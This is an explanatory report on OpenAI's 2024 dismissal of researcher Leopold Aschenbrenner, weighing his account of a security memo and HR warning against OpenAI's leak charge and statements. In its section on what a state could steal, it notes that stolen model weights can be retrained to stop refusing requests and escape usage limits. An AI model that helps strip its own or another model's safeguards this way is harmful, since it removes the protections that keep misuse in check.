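# The 2024 dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner from OpenAI after his security memo

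## The researcher, the company and the order of events

In April 2024 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a young researcher on its team studying how to control AI more capable than people. He says a major reason was an internal memo he shared with board members, which called the company's security too weak to stop foreign theft. OpenAI says his security concerns did not lead to his departure, and that he had leaked confidential information.

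Most of what outsiders know about the memo comes from Aschenbrenner himself, especially his long June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. Patel introduces him as a friend, and the episode also launched Aschenbrenner's essays and investment firm. OpenAI's side consists of a few sentences from a spokesperson, which Goldman (2025) included alongside Aschenbrenner's account in a Fortune profile, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*.

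### Aschenbrenner before and at OpenAI

Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany, the son of two doctors. He enrolled at Columbia University at 15 and graduated as valedictorian at 19. At 17 he won a grant from the economist Tyler Cowen. He also helped found Columbia's chapter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which causes do the most good and took up AI safety early.

That network led him to the FTX Future Fund, a charity with a staff of four that planned to give away billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. In November 2022 Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed in a fraud, and the charity collapsed with it. Goldman notes that there is no evidence that anyone at the charity knew about the stolen money. Aschenbrenner told Patel he concluded that people, himself included, excuse too much in successful chief executives. He joined OpenAI some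 months after the collapse.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was a colleague of Aschenbrenner's at OpenAI, had a stalled proposal for marking ChatGPT's output as machine-written. He told Goldman that Aschenbrenner immediately offered to take responsibility for getting it adopted. A current OpenAI researcher recalled that Aschenbrenner was willing to annoy his superiors "to a degree I found alarming". Two people said they had overheard him at a holiday party telling the head of another AI company how many specialised chips OpenAI had. Aschenbrenner and the other company's head both deny this through spokespeople, and Goldman writes that the alleged remark had nothing to do with the firing. Aschenbrenner concedes that he was "probably annoying at times" about security.

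### The superalignment team

OpenAI announced Aschenbrenner's team, Superalignment, on 5 July 2023. "Alignment" means getting an AI system to do what people intend. The standard method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give answers they prefer. This works only while the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. A system much more capable than its raters might write a million lines of code that none of them could judge.

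OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the goal of solving this problem within four years. The company planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability and put many copies to work on the harder versions of the problem. It promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. Besides its authors, *Introducing Superalignment* lists one person as a contributor, Aschenbrenner.

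The four-year horizon comes up again in the dispute over the leak, because Aschenbrenner says OpenAI objected to his line about planning for 2027–2028. The horizon was not secret. Later that July, Leike gave it as "by mid-2027" in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan (2023).

### What a state could steal

An AI company has two things a spy might want to steal. One is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Training sets those numbers and is the expensive part. Aschenbrenner roughly estimated to Patel, based on a rumoured chip count, that the machines used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, cost about $500 million. Someone who copies the weights avoids that expense and needs only enough hardware to run the model. They can also retrain the copy to stop refusing requests, and the usage limits on the company's servers no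 longer apply. The company still has the original, so it may not notice the theft.

The other is algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for building better models. Someone can take these without taking any weights, either in a few pages of notes or in memory, and a good method stays useful for later models. Weights are a very large file, so a company can watch for large files going out. Protecting methods means controlling who reads which documents and whom they talk to, which is much less pleasant in a research lab. Both sides of the dispute concerned this second kind of control. Aschenbrenner complained that foreign actors could take OpenAI's secrets, and OpenAI accused him of leaking some.

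A government's reasons for stealing AI technology depend partly on how powerful it expects the technology to become. Aschenbrenner told Patel that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, will be "absolutely decisive for national power", and he worried most about China. A government that expects less could still want to save its own companies years of work, or to learn what a rival's military will soon be able to buy. This report uses "state theft" to mean such theft by a government's intelligence services or by people working for them.

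### The board crisis of November 2023

The board of a non-profit controlled OpenAI and was responsible for keeping the company to its stated mission. In November 2023 Sutskever and other directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying they had lost confidence in him. Hetzner (2024) recounts in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues* that Satya Nadella, the head of OpenAI's main investor, Microsoft, quickly negotiated Altman's return amid fears that the company would split. Days later Sutskever apologised for his part.

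While Altman was out, employees circulated a letter calling for his return, and nearly all of them signed it. Aschenbrenner was among the "very few" who did not, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. Patel put the number of holdouts at about eight, and Aschenbrenner agreed that there were not many. He recalled that the most senior were Leike and "Andrej", presumably Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of the company. He says he was pressured to sign but refused. He thought the old board should probably resign, but he disliked the letter's terms.

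Nearly all of the staff signed the letter five months before Aschenbrenner was fired. He was one of the few who did not, and he worked under Sutskever. He says a company lawyer later asked him what he had been doing during those days.

### The cliff

OpenAI paid its researchers partly in equity, a stake in the company's value. This equity normally "vests", meaning the employee comes to own it in instalments over several years. Nothing vests until the first anniversary, known as the "cliff", when a large instalment vests at once, so someone who leaves the day before owns none of it.

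Aschenbrenner told Patel that the company fired him "right before my cliff". It still offered him the equity, worth close to a million dollars, if he signed a non-disclosure agreement, and he refused. His refusal is modest evidence of his sincerity, since he gave up the money to be able to talk, but it is not evidence that he is right about why he was fired. By the time he told the story, he also had wealthy backers for a new firm, so the loss may have hurt him less than it would most 22-year-olds.

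If Aschenbrenner's vesting cliff was the usual one year, he started at OpenAI in the spring of 2023, shortly before the company announced the superalignment team.

### The first report

Erin Woo and Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information, a technology news site, broke the news of the firing. Citing one person with knowledge of the matter, they reported that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaking. Izmailov worked on AI reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. It was not clear what the two had allegedly leaked. The reporters called Aschenbrenner an ally of Sutskever and noted that the firings were among the first staff changes to surface since Altman regained his board seat in March, after an investigation led by the board cleared him.

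Other outlets summarised The Information's article, so their reports do not independently confirm it. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that the firings followed an internal investigation, and The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* places them "after an internal power struggle". LatestLY's version (2024) is dated 13 April, so The Information had published by then.

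In April, press reports mentioned an alleged leak and hinted that the dismissal was factional revenge. Aschenbrenner's own explanation, that he was dismissed over the memo, became public in June.

### Timeline

In the table, "agreed" means that both sides have said it or that it is on the public record and undisputed. The brainstorming document is a text on preparedness, safety and security that Aschenbrenner shared outside the company. He says OpenAI told him this document was the leak.

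| When | Event | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | An intruder gets into OpenAI's internal employee forum | Press report (The New York Times, July 2024) |
| 2023, probably spring | Aschenbrenner joins OpenAI | Year agreed, month unknown |
| 5 July 2023 | OpenAI announces the superalignment team | Agreed |
| About September 2023 | He writes the brainstorming document, which he shares with three outside researchers | Asserted by Aschenbrenner |
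| 2023, month unknown | He writes the security memo and shows it to colleagues and some of the leadership | Asserted by Aschenbrenner |
| A few weeks after the memo | A "major security incident" occurs | Asserted by Aschenbrenner; nature unknown |
| After the incident | He shares the memo with a couple of board members | Agreed that he raised security concerns with the board; date unknown |
| Within days or weeks of that | Leadership shows its displeasure, and the human resources department gives him a formal warning | Asserted by Aschenbrenner; exact date unknown |
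| November 2023 | The board removes Altman, who soon returns; Aschenbrenner does not sign the employee letter | Crisis agreed; his not signing is his own statement |
| "A few months before" the firing | OpenAI promotes him, with Sutskever's praise | Asserted by Aschenbrenner |
| March 2024 | Altman regains his board seat | Agreed |
| April 2024, by the 13th | A lawyer questions him, the company goes through his files and fires him | Firing and charge of leaking agreed; the questioning asserted by Aschenbrenner |
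| 14 May 2024 | Sutskever and Leike announce that they are leaving; the team dissolves | Agreed |
| June 2024 | He publishes his essays, gives the interview and announces his investment firm | Agreed |

The date of the brainstorming document is an inference from two remarks Aschenbrenner made to Patel. He said that he wrote it "a couple of months" after the team was announced, and that it was more than six months old when the company asked him about it. Both remarks fit a date around September 2023. The date of the firing is also consistent with his account. He spoke about a week after the two team leaders left and said the lawyer had questioned him a bit over a month earlier, which points to the first half of April.

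The memo is the most important event and much harder to date. Aschenbrenner says only that he wrote it "last year", and what he told Patel doesn't establish whether he went to the board before or after the November crisis. If he went before, the directors who read the memo were on the board that soon removed Altman, and a returning management might have seen it as part of the same fight. If he went after, he was complaining to the board that came in with Altman's return, and factions matter less to the story. The gap between the HR warning and the firing is equally uncertain. It could be anywhere from two and a half months to most of a year, and Transformer says only "several months". The promotion came sometime in the same period. If it followed the warning, leadership cannot have held the memo against him very consistently, at least at first.

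### The essays and the fund

Two months after he was fired, Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a 165-page series of essays arguing that AI would match human experts within a few years and that the United States was unprepared. The Free Press summarizes its message as a call to see AI as the gravest national security challenge since the atomic bomb. The essays made the memo's concern public in general terms. In them, Aschenbrenner predicted that Chinese spies would target AI companies. Stephen Witt of The New Yorker counts this among the predictions that have come true, in a passage quoted in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* by the blogger Varun (2026).

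The same month, he announced an investment firm, also called Situational Awareness, backed by Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. The firm bets on companies that stand to gain from the growth of AI. Its capital reached $45 billion before a collapse in July 2026 left it with about $10 billion, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*. The firm survived, and in November 2026 Dina (2026) reported in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* that it had lost 65% after fees in the third quarter.

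By the time Aschenbrenner first told his story in public, he was also asking investors to trust his judgement about AI, and a reputation as the man OpenAI had fired for seeing a danger early could help him. Goldman reports that some former colleagues wondered whether he had been preparing the fund while still at OpenAI, because it launched so soon after he was fired. Two months is fast, but he could probably have done it in that time, since he had well-connected friends, no job and a talk on the same themes that he had already given to the whole company.

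## Aschenbrenner's account of the memo and the firing

Aschenbrenner gave his side in about fifteen minutes of a four-and-a-half-hour interview with Patel. Patel's site has an edited transcript, and a podcast site has a rough machine transcript of the audio. The two mostly agree, but the editor took out some hedges, including one before the most quoted sentence.

When Patel asked whether The Information's report was accurate, Aschenbrenner first went through what OpenAI said he had leaked and then mentioned the memo, although by his account the trouble began with the memo.

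### The memo and its first readers

In 2023 Aschenbrenner argued in an internal memo that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or important algorithmic secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of members of the leadership, who "mostly said it was helpful". He doesn't say how long the memo was, what measures it proposed or whether it described particular weaknesses, and Patel didn't ask.

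Other parts of the interview suggest the reasoning behind it. He told Patel that the theft of GPT-4's weights would not matter much in itself. His concern was AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any job a skilled person can do at a computer), which he expected around 2027. In his view, security that can resist Chinese intelligence takes years to build, so a company that waits until its weights are valuable will start too late.

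He thought people underrated algorithmic secrets even more. He estimated that better methods add half an order of magnitude a year, the equivalent of having about three times as many chips. By that estimate, a two-year lead in methods is equivalent to having ten times as many chips, and a four-year lead to having a hundred times as many. A rival who stole the methods would eliminate that advantage without buying any more chips.

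The memo was urgent if you accept that forecast, but it could easily look overwrought if you don't, even if all its technical points were right.

He says leadership accepted the point in words only. When he raised security, they would tell him it was the "number one priority", but he says they didn't treat it as one when it came to investing serious resources or making trade-offs for basic measures. He compares this to the promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing power for the superalignment team, which he says the company used to recruit people and then didn't keep. The computing promise was public and specific, so outsiders can ask what became of it. Colleagues who were there may know what he means about security, but others can't check the claim from the interview because he gives no budget, date or example of a measure that leadership turned down.

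### The board and the HR warning

Aschenbrenner says that a few weeks after he wrote the memo, a major security incident, which he doesn't identify, prompted him to share it with a couple of board members. Within days, he says, leadership made it very clear that they were unhappy he had done this. He says, "Apparently, the board hassled leadership about security."

Aschenbrenner wasn't present and is passing on what he had heard or worked out, as his word "apparently" indicates. If he is right, the memo had some effect, and leadership's anger is easy to understand. A couple of leaders had already seen the memo, and the response had mostly been friendly. As far as he says, the text was the same when leadership got angry, but he had since shared it with the board. This suggests that leadership objected more to his going to the board than to his argument.

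Then he got an official warning from human resources (HR) for sharing the memo with the board. He says the HR person told him it was "racist" and "unconstructive" to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party, so the objection seems to have been to the memo's argument and not only to how he shared it.

The AI commentator thezvi wrote in *OpenAI #8* that neither objection makes any sense. That is fair if the memo was about access controls and monitoring. If it asked OpenAI to scrutinize employees with ties to China more closely, HR would have had a legitimate concern, though hardly a reason to keep the subject from the board. Without the memo's text, there is no way to know which it recommended.

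Aschenbrenner heard the HR remark himself, so it is better evidence than his statement about the board, but it is still his paraphrase of one unnamed person, some months later. He did not read from a written warning in the interview. A formal warning is normally written down, and either side could resolve much of the uncertainty by releasing it.

He also concedes that he "probably wasn't at [his] most diplomatic" and could have been more politically savvy. A former OpenAI staffer likewise described him to Goldman as "a bit abrasive", so his manner may also have contributed to the warning.

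Patel offered OpenAI's best defence, that Aschenbrenner had gone outside the chain of command. He then answered it himself by saying that the board needs to hear this kind of thing because it is supposed to make sure that OpenAI follows its mission. Another answer, which neither of them gave, is that Aschenbrenner had tried the chain of command first, since by his account members of the leadership had read the memo weeks before any director did.

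### The lawyer and the search

In April 2024 the company called him in for a talk with a lawyer, which "quickly turned adversarial". He says the lawyer asked about his views on AI progress and AGI, how much security AGI would need, and whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked whether he and the superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had done during the board crisis. The investigators then talked to a couple of his colleagues and fired him. They had gone through his messages and documents from his whole time at OpenAI, and "that's when they found the leak".

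If this order of events is right, OpenAI started looking before it knew of any leak by Aschenbrenner. To thezvi, it looks as if the company was searching for a reason to fire him.

But one of the charges against Aschenbrenner was that he hadn't been forthcoming about who had received the brainstorming document, so someone must have asked him about that, and no such question appears on his list. In the audio Patel published, Aschenbrenner ends the list with "things like that", which the editor cut. So the list was a selection, and he naturally remembered or chose the questions that reflect worst on OpenAI. If the lawyer also asked what he had shared outside the company, the interview looks more like an ordinary leak inquiry.

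He also doesn't mention Pavel Izmailov, whom OpenAI fired at the same time for alleged leaking and who has no part in the story of the memo. Two dismissals on the same charge suggest that the company really was looking for leaks. But investigators looking for leaks don't need to ask employees about their loyalty or what they did during Altman's ouster. If Aschenbrenner reports those questions accurately, the company also wanted to know where his loyalties lay.

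### The brainstorming document

The main charge against Aschenbrenner, and the one OpenAI gave its staff, was leaking. Aschenbrenner says that when he and others pressed the company to say what he had leaked, it named a single document. He had spent a day writing down ideas in it about the preparedness, safety and security measures needed on the way to AGI, and then shared it with three outside researchers for feedback.

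Aschenbrenner says he checked the document for sensitive material before sharing it and removed a reference to a future cluster, a large group of linked computers for training AI. A link to some internal slides remained, but the outsiders couldn't open it. The redaction shows that he took care, and also that the original contained material he knew to be confidential, but it leaves open whether he removed all of it.

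He pushed OpenAI to say what was confidential in the version he sent out. The company, he says, came back with a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028. His answer is that the superalignment team had announced a four-year planning horizon a couple of months before he wrote the document. (Transformer places that horizon in an OpenAI "Preparedness document", but it comes from the superalignment announcement.)

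He also says that a colleague had mentioned the horizon on a podcast a couple of weeks earlier. The edited transcript names the colleague as "Jan", presumably Leike, but the machine transcript has "John", which may be right because Patel's previous guest was John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder. Either way, a remark from May 2024 can't show what was public in 2023, though Leike's July 2023 interview with Filan can.

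The public horizon doesn't perfectly match the line in the document. The four-year goal was about controlling superintelligence, and OpenAI didn't predict AGI by then. It wrote that superintelligence "could arrive this decade", stressed its uncertainty about the pace, and distinguished superintelligence from AGI in a footnote. So thezvi goes a little too far in equating the line with the team's official public mission.

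But the date follows almost directly from the public plan, which relied on automated researchers to finish the work in time and so required something close to AGI before mid-2027. An outsider who had read the plan would have learned very little from Aschenbrenner's date.

It would also help to know whether the date was Aschenbrenner's own or one that management had adopted for internal planning. He told Patel that the document contained his own ideas, and 2027–2028 is his own forecast. A researcher's opinion about the future is not obviously a company secret, though the case for calling a planning date one would be somewhat stronger.

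In the edited transcript, the line is about planning for AGI by 2027–2028 "and not setting timelines for preparedness". The machine transcript has "that setting" instead of "not setting", which may just be an error. If "not" is correct, outsiders may have learned from the line that OpenAI had no deadlines for its own safety preparations. That would have been new and embarrassing information, and the four-year horizon does not address it. Aschenbrenner doesn't explain the phrase.

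His other defence is that sharing safety ideas with outside researchers was "totally normal at OpenAI at the time". Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave this some support in their 2026 open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, where they wrote that the company encouraged staff to draw on independent safety organisations. But they were describing a later period, and they had the same reason as Aschenbrenner to call such contacts normal, because OpenAI had just fired them too, for a "breach of trust" according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026).

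Patel called the leak charge "pretty thin", and on Aschenbrenner's description it is. The three outside researchers could say whether that description is accurate, but he doesn't name them. He also doesn't say what OpenAI's written policy was, or whether he had asked anyone's permission. Many companies forbid staff to send out internal documents without approval, whatever they contain. If OpenAI had such a rule, he could have broken it even if the document was harmless, as he says.

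### The two smaller charges

OpenAI also said that he had been "unforthcoming" during the investigation. Aschenbrenner replies that he couldn't at first remember who had received the document, only that he had discussed the ideas with some outside researchers. The document was more than six months old and had taken him a day to write. He had shared it as a Google Doc from his OpenAI email account, not as a screenshot.

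That last detail helps him most, because the company could look up the recipients in its own records, as thezvi also points out, and he had nothing to gain by hiding their names. But someone with something to hide would also say "I forgot," and the lawyer may not have been inclined to give Aschenbrenner the benefit of the doubt.

The other charge was that he had engaged on policy in a way the company didn't like. He had told a couple of outside researchers, one of them at a think tank, that he expected AGI to become a government project. OpenAI's evidence was a five- or six-month-old direct message, found by the investigators, in which Aschenbrenner had described the conversation to a friendly colleague. The audio Patel published makes this clearer than the edited transcript, which can sound as though the message itself was the offence.

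He says he was discussing this view with many people in the field and thought it well within the company's norms. He also said he had spoken to a few dozen former colleagues about the firing, and that they all reacted with something like "that's insane". Thezvi writes that several dozen former colleagues confirmed that such talk was normal, which goes further than what Aschenbrenner said. Their reaction may have been sympathy for a friend who had just lost his job.

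This charge makes it more believable that the lawyer asked, as he says, whether the government should be involved in AGI. That is an odd question in a leak inquiry, but it makes sense if the company already disliked what he was telling outsiders on that subject.

### "A major reason"

Within a few minutes, Aschenbrenner describes the memo's part in his dismissal in several ways:

- OpenAI made it "very explicit" that the memo was "a major reason".
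- OpenAI told him that he wouldn't have lost his job if not for the memo.
- OpenAI told him that this was a firing and not a warning because of the earlier warning over the memo.

Saying the memo was "a major reason" for the firing is different from saying Aschenbrenner "wouldn't have lost his job if not for the memo." The first claim makes the memo a large contributing factor, meaning that it played a large part in the decision, whether or not it was decisive. The second makes it a but-for cause, meaning that he would have kept his job without it.

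His remark about the earlier warning also implies that he would not have been fired without the memo. Suppose OpenAI thought the brainstorming document deserved a warning, and that it fires people who already have one. Then either the memo or the document alone would have left him employed with one warning, and he would have lost his job only because of both. In that case, OpenAI could truthfully say that it fired him over a leak, and he could truthfully say that he lost his job because of the memo, but both explanations would be incomplete.

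In the edited transcript of his interview with Patel, Aschenbrenner quotes OpenAI as telling him that "the reason this is a firing and not a warning" was the security memo. Transformer and thezvi both repeat this as a direct quotation. But in the audio Patel published, Aschenbrenner introduces the sentence with "I think it was something like", so he was paraphrasing from memory about a month after the firing.

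Patel then asked whether he meant sharing the memo with the board, and Aschenbrenner said he meant the warning he had received for it. He made the same correction when the subject came up again a few minutes later.

The version with the warning is probably closest to what Aschenbrenner heard. He settles on it when pressed, and it is something a person carrying out a dismissal might say. A company that has already brought in a lawyer is unlikely to tell an employee that it is firing him for complaining to the board, but telling him that he has already had one warning is routine. Aschenbrenner doesn't say who told him this, or whether that person had made the decision.

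This version makes the firing easier for OpenAI to defend, because much depends on why HR warned Aschenbrenner. If HR warned him for telling directors that security was weak, OpenAI fired him partly for doing something that directors should want employees to do. If HR instead objected to his manner, or to the way he circulated a memo about the company's weak points, OpenAI could say that it fired him for being careless twice. Aschenbrenner says the warning was for sharing the memo with the board, and OpenAI denies that the concerns he raised led to his departure.

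Others have stated Aschenbrenner's claim more strongly than he did. Goldman writes that he argued the memo was the "real reason" for his dismissal, but in the interview he describes leaking as OpenAI's main claim and the memo as "another thing".

Aschenbrenner also gives other reasons why leadership might have wanted him gone. He hadn't signed the letter calling for Altman's return, had pressed leadership to keep the company's public commitments, and had asked whether building AGI infrastructure with authoritarian governments was consistent with OpenAI's mission and the national interest. He told Patel it would have been reasonable for OpenAI to say that it no longer trusted him to toe the company line, and to part ways. This is generous, but it weakens his case, because if managers distrusted him for all those reasons, they might have found an occasion to fire him even if he had never written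 the memo.

### The equity he turned down

Walker (2025) writes in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* that the instalment that vests at the cliff is usually 25% of an employee's package. Aschenbrenner doesn't say whether the nearly $1 million he refused was that first instalment or the whole package. He is more specific in the audio than in the edited transcript about what he wouldn't sign, calling it a "non disparagement" agreement, which is a promise not to criticise the company.

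Other people leaving OpenAI faced harsher terms. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, had seen an exit agreement that barred former employees from criticising the company for life. Those who refused to sign could lose vested equity. Aschenbrenner said his situation was "a little different". He hadn't reached his vesting cliff, so OpenAI was offering him something extra to sign rather than threatening to take away what he already owned.

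Because Aschenbrenner was so close to his vesting cliff, thezvi doubts the timing was a coincidence and suspects OpenAI fired him early to gain leverage over him. This isn't very convincing, because if the exit agreement could cost people their vested equity, the company would have had much the same leverage a few weeks later. It doesn't look like an attempt to save money either, since OpenAI offered him the equity anyway. With the date approaching, managers may simply have had to decide whether to keep him.

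The offer is also weak evidence about the memo. OpenAI was asking departing employees in general for this kind of promise, so it need not have been worried about what Aschenbrenner in particular might reveal. His refusal made the interview possible. When Patel suggested that someone who had signed couldn't have said these things on a podcast, Aschenbrenner answered, "Quite possibly not."

### How far to believe him

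Aschenbrenner gives the number of outside readers, the passage he removed and the line the company objected to, and he says that HR issued a formal warning. Inventing such details would have been risky, since OpenAI has the files and could contradict much of his account.

Patel thought OpenAI had counted the memo to the board as part of the leak, and began to say how strange that was. Aschenbrenner corrected him, even though the misunderstanding made OpenAI look worse, and said the leak charge was only about the brainstorming document.

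On the other hand, Patel was a friendly interviewer. He had received a grant of about $20,000 from the Future Fund, where Aschenbrenner worked, and says it supported him for about six months after college. The two had been in close contact for a year. Later in the interview, Patel said he was impressed that a 22-year-old with no savings had made a fuss when richer colleagues kept quiet. Patel raised an objection on OpenAI's behalf, but he never asked to see the warning, and he never asked when Aschenbrenner had written the memo or exactly what the lawyer had asked about documents.

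Aschenbrenner was launching his essays and an investment firm, which gave him a reason to tell the story of his firing in the way that suited him best. Patel's announcement of 4 June 2024, which Aschenbrenner reposted in For Our Posterity's *Dwarkesh podcast on SITUATIONAL AWARENESS*, lists "leaving OpenAI and starting an AGI investment firm" as a single topic. Aschenbrenner told Patel that almost everyone who understood AI was constrained in what they could say, and that he wanted the firm to give him independence. His account of the firing fits that pitch very well, though it could still be true.

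HR probably gave Aschenbrenner a warning after he went to the board, since he would be foolish to invent one. Somebody quite probably mentioned the warning when OpenAI fired him, though not necessarily in the words that people now quote. His account is less reliable on why leadership wanted him out, because he was not present when they decided.

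## OpenAI's account and where the two conflict

OpenAI has said little publicly about why it fired Aschenbrenner. Its spokespeople told two news organisations in the summer of 2024 that his security concerns were not the reason. They didn't mention a leak in the sentences that reporters quoted.

### What the spokespeople said

OpenAI gave its first statement to Business Insider in June, after Patel released his interview. A spokesperson said that the issues Aschenbrenner had raised internally and with the board were not the reasons for his dismissal, according to NDTV, an Indian broadcaster that carried the statement. Goldman quotes the spokesperson as saying that the concerns "did not lead to his separation". OpenAI also said that it disagreed with "many of the claims he has since made about our work". Few people seem to have noticed the statement, and Thezvi, writing more than a week after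 the interview, thought that OpenAI hadn't responded.

The second came from Liz Bourgeois in a New York Times article of 4 July, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser ran as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). She said the company appreciated "the concerns Leopold raised while at OpenAI" and that "this did not lead to his separation". She repeated the June sentence disagreeing with his claims and added that the disagreement covered "his characterizations of our security", including what he had said about the early-2023 breach.

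The two statements share whole phrases, so OpenAI appears to have used a prepared line twice. The repetition adds no evidence, though OpenAI presumably chose the wording with care. Goldman writes that OpenAI also disputed Aschenbrenner's claims about the circumstances of his departure, but the quoted words are narrower. They are about "our work" and, in July, security. On the firing itself, OpenAI denied only that his concerns had led to it.

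The public learned of the leaking charge from other sources. The Information attributed it to one unnamed person. Goldman writes that OpenAI "officially" cited leaking, but she doesn't quote anyone. The Times attributes the charge to Aschenbrenner, who is also the only source for what OpenAI told its staff and which document the company meant. Nearly every detail of the accusation therefore comes from him, and he had no reason to make it sound worse than it was. He told Patel that he was giving the company's answer about the leak "in full", and OpenAI has never publicly corrected him.

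Reporters have also misreported the allegation. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) cites The Information for the claim that OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking to journalists, which would be a different offence from sending a document to three researchers. But the opening of The Information's article names no recipient, and neither Aschenbrenner nor OpenAI's spokespeople mentioned journalists. NDTV confused the brainstorming document with the security memo, which makes Aschenbrenner seem to concede that he lost his job for leaking.

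The Times also reported that Aschenbrenner argued his dismissal was politically motivated. He hadn't put it that way when he described the firing to Patel. This claim fits the lawyer's alleged questions about loyalty and the board crisis better than it fits the memo, and OpenAI's prepared statement doesn't address it. If the dismissal was about loyalty, a spokesperson could truthfully say that security concerns did not cause it.

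### Letters from Congress

On 22 July 2024 five U.S. senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, sent Altman twelve questions (U.S. Senate, 2024). They asked whether employees had raised concerns about OpenAI's cybersecurity practices, and how the company would stop foreign adversaries from stealing its models or research. They also noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict policies against retaliation, and asked whether it followed such policies itself. The senators didn't name Aschenbrenner, but they cited the Times article in which Bourgeois had answered him.

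Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to the senators on 31 July. According to NDTV, he promised that the company would not enforce non-disparagement agreements, with some exceptions. He did not answer their question about whether employees had raised cybersecurity concerns. Bourgeois had said publicly four weeks earlier that OpenAI appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner raised, but answering yes to the senators would have invited them to ask what had happened to him.

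Kwon did respond to one of Aschenbrenner's other complaints, that OpenAI broke its promise of 20% of its computing power for superalignment. He wrote that OpenAI was keeping the promise, and that it had always covered safety work across the company over several years, not just one team. Aschenbrenner's complaint was about his own team's work, so both men could be right if OpenAI was using the computing power for other safety projects or planned to use it later. People who joined the team because of the promise would still have reason to feel misled.

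In August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan also wrote to OpenAI about its protections for whistleblowers and questioned whether the federal government needed to step in, according to Orrick's *Congressmembers write to tech firm on its non-disparagement clauses* (2024). They also asked about a new "Integrity Line" for employees to report concerns, CapEdge reported. If the line was new in mid-2024, Aschenbrenner probably couldn't have used it in 2023, which weakens the complaint that he ignored the proper channels.

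The Press Herald (2024) reported that Hannah Wong, another OpenAI spokesperson, said the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues, including with government bodies. She was describing the policy in general, so her statement doesn't show whether managers had respected that right the year before.

In his letter of 1 August, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked OpenAI about non-disclosure agreements and about employees who had sought permission to take information to federal authorities. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a reply. Even a complete reply would not have settled much, because it would probably have left out Aschenbrenner, who had taken his memo to the board.

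### The Musk trial

Aschenbrenner's dismissal doesn't seem to have come up when Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, took the company to trial in 2026. A lawsuit can force a company to say more than it would tell a reporter or a senator, but this one was about Musk's accusation that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had turned OpenAI into a moneymaking business behind his back. The judge accepted the jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

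Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman in November 2023, testified that the board had acted on a pattern of behaviour that included "his resistance of board oversight", according to Fortune (2026). Sutskever confirmed in his testimony that he had written a memo to the board that year accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying".

If Toner is right, leadership is more likely to have resented an employee who gave directors a reason to ask hard questions. But she and Sutskever had both acted against Altman and were explaining why. Toner also left the board in November 2023, months before the firing, so she could not have seen how the company decided on it.

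### The case for OpenAI

OpenAI has a better case than its two short statements suggest, and much of it follows from Aschenbrenner's own views. He believed that a rival who learned OpenAI's methods would gain years of progress. A company that agreed with him would have to stop letting researchers decide what to share outside the company. Aschenbrenner checked the brainstorming document himself and may have done it well, but a rule that leaves the judgement to the author gives no protection against one who is careless or working for somebody else.

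The weak point in OpenAI's account is timing. Aschenbrenner shared the document in about September 2023, when he says this was normal. If OpenAI became stricter later, it could have reminded people of the rules before firing someone over an old document. Korbak and colleagues made a similar complaint after their own dismissals, writing that when normal conduct suddenly becomes grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". OpenAI could reply that its written policy had never changed and people had got used to ignoring it. It hasn't published the policy that applied to Aschenbrenner, so nobody outside the company can check.

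The leak is also the easier reason for dismissal to defend legally. According to a lawyer quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), California protects employees from dismissal for reporting wrongdoing internally or to the government, but not to private outsiders. This helps OpenAI if the leak was the true reason, but it also gives a company with several reasons for firing someone an incentive to cite the leak.

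OpenAI has ordinary reasons for keeping quiet about the rest, so its silence about the HR warning is not an admission. An employer that publicly describes a former employee's misconduct risks a lawsuit, and it can be hard to explain why a document was confidential without revealing what was in it. OpenAI also gave no specifics in October 2026, when it alleged a pattern of misconduct by three dismissed safety staff, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

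Still, OpenAI answered Aschenbrenner twice. It denied one claim about the firing but did not address the others. If HR had never warned him, a spokesperson could have said so without revealing anything confidential. OpenAI never denied the warning, which is slight evidence that he received one.

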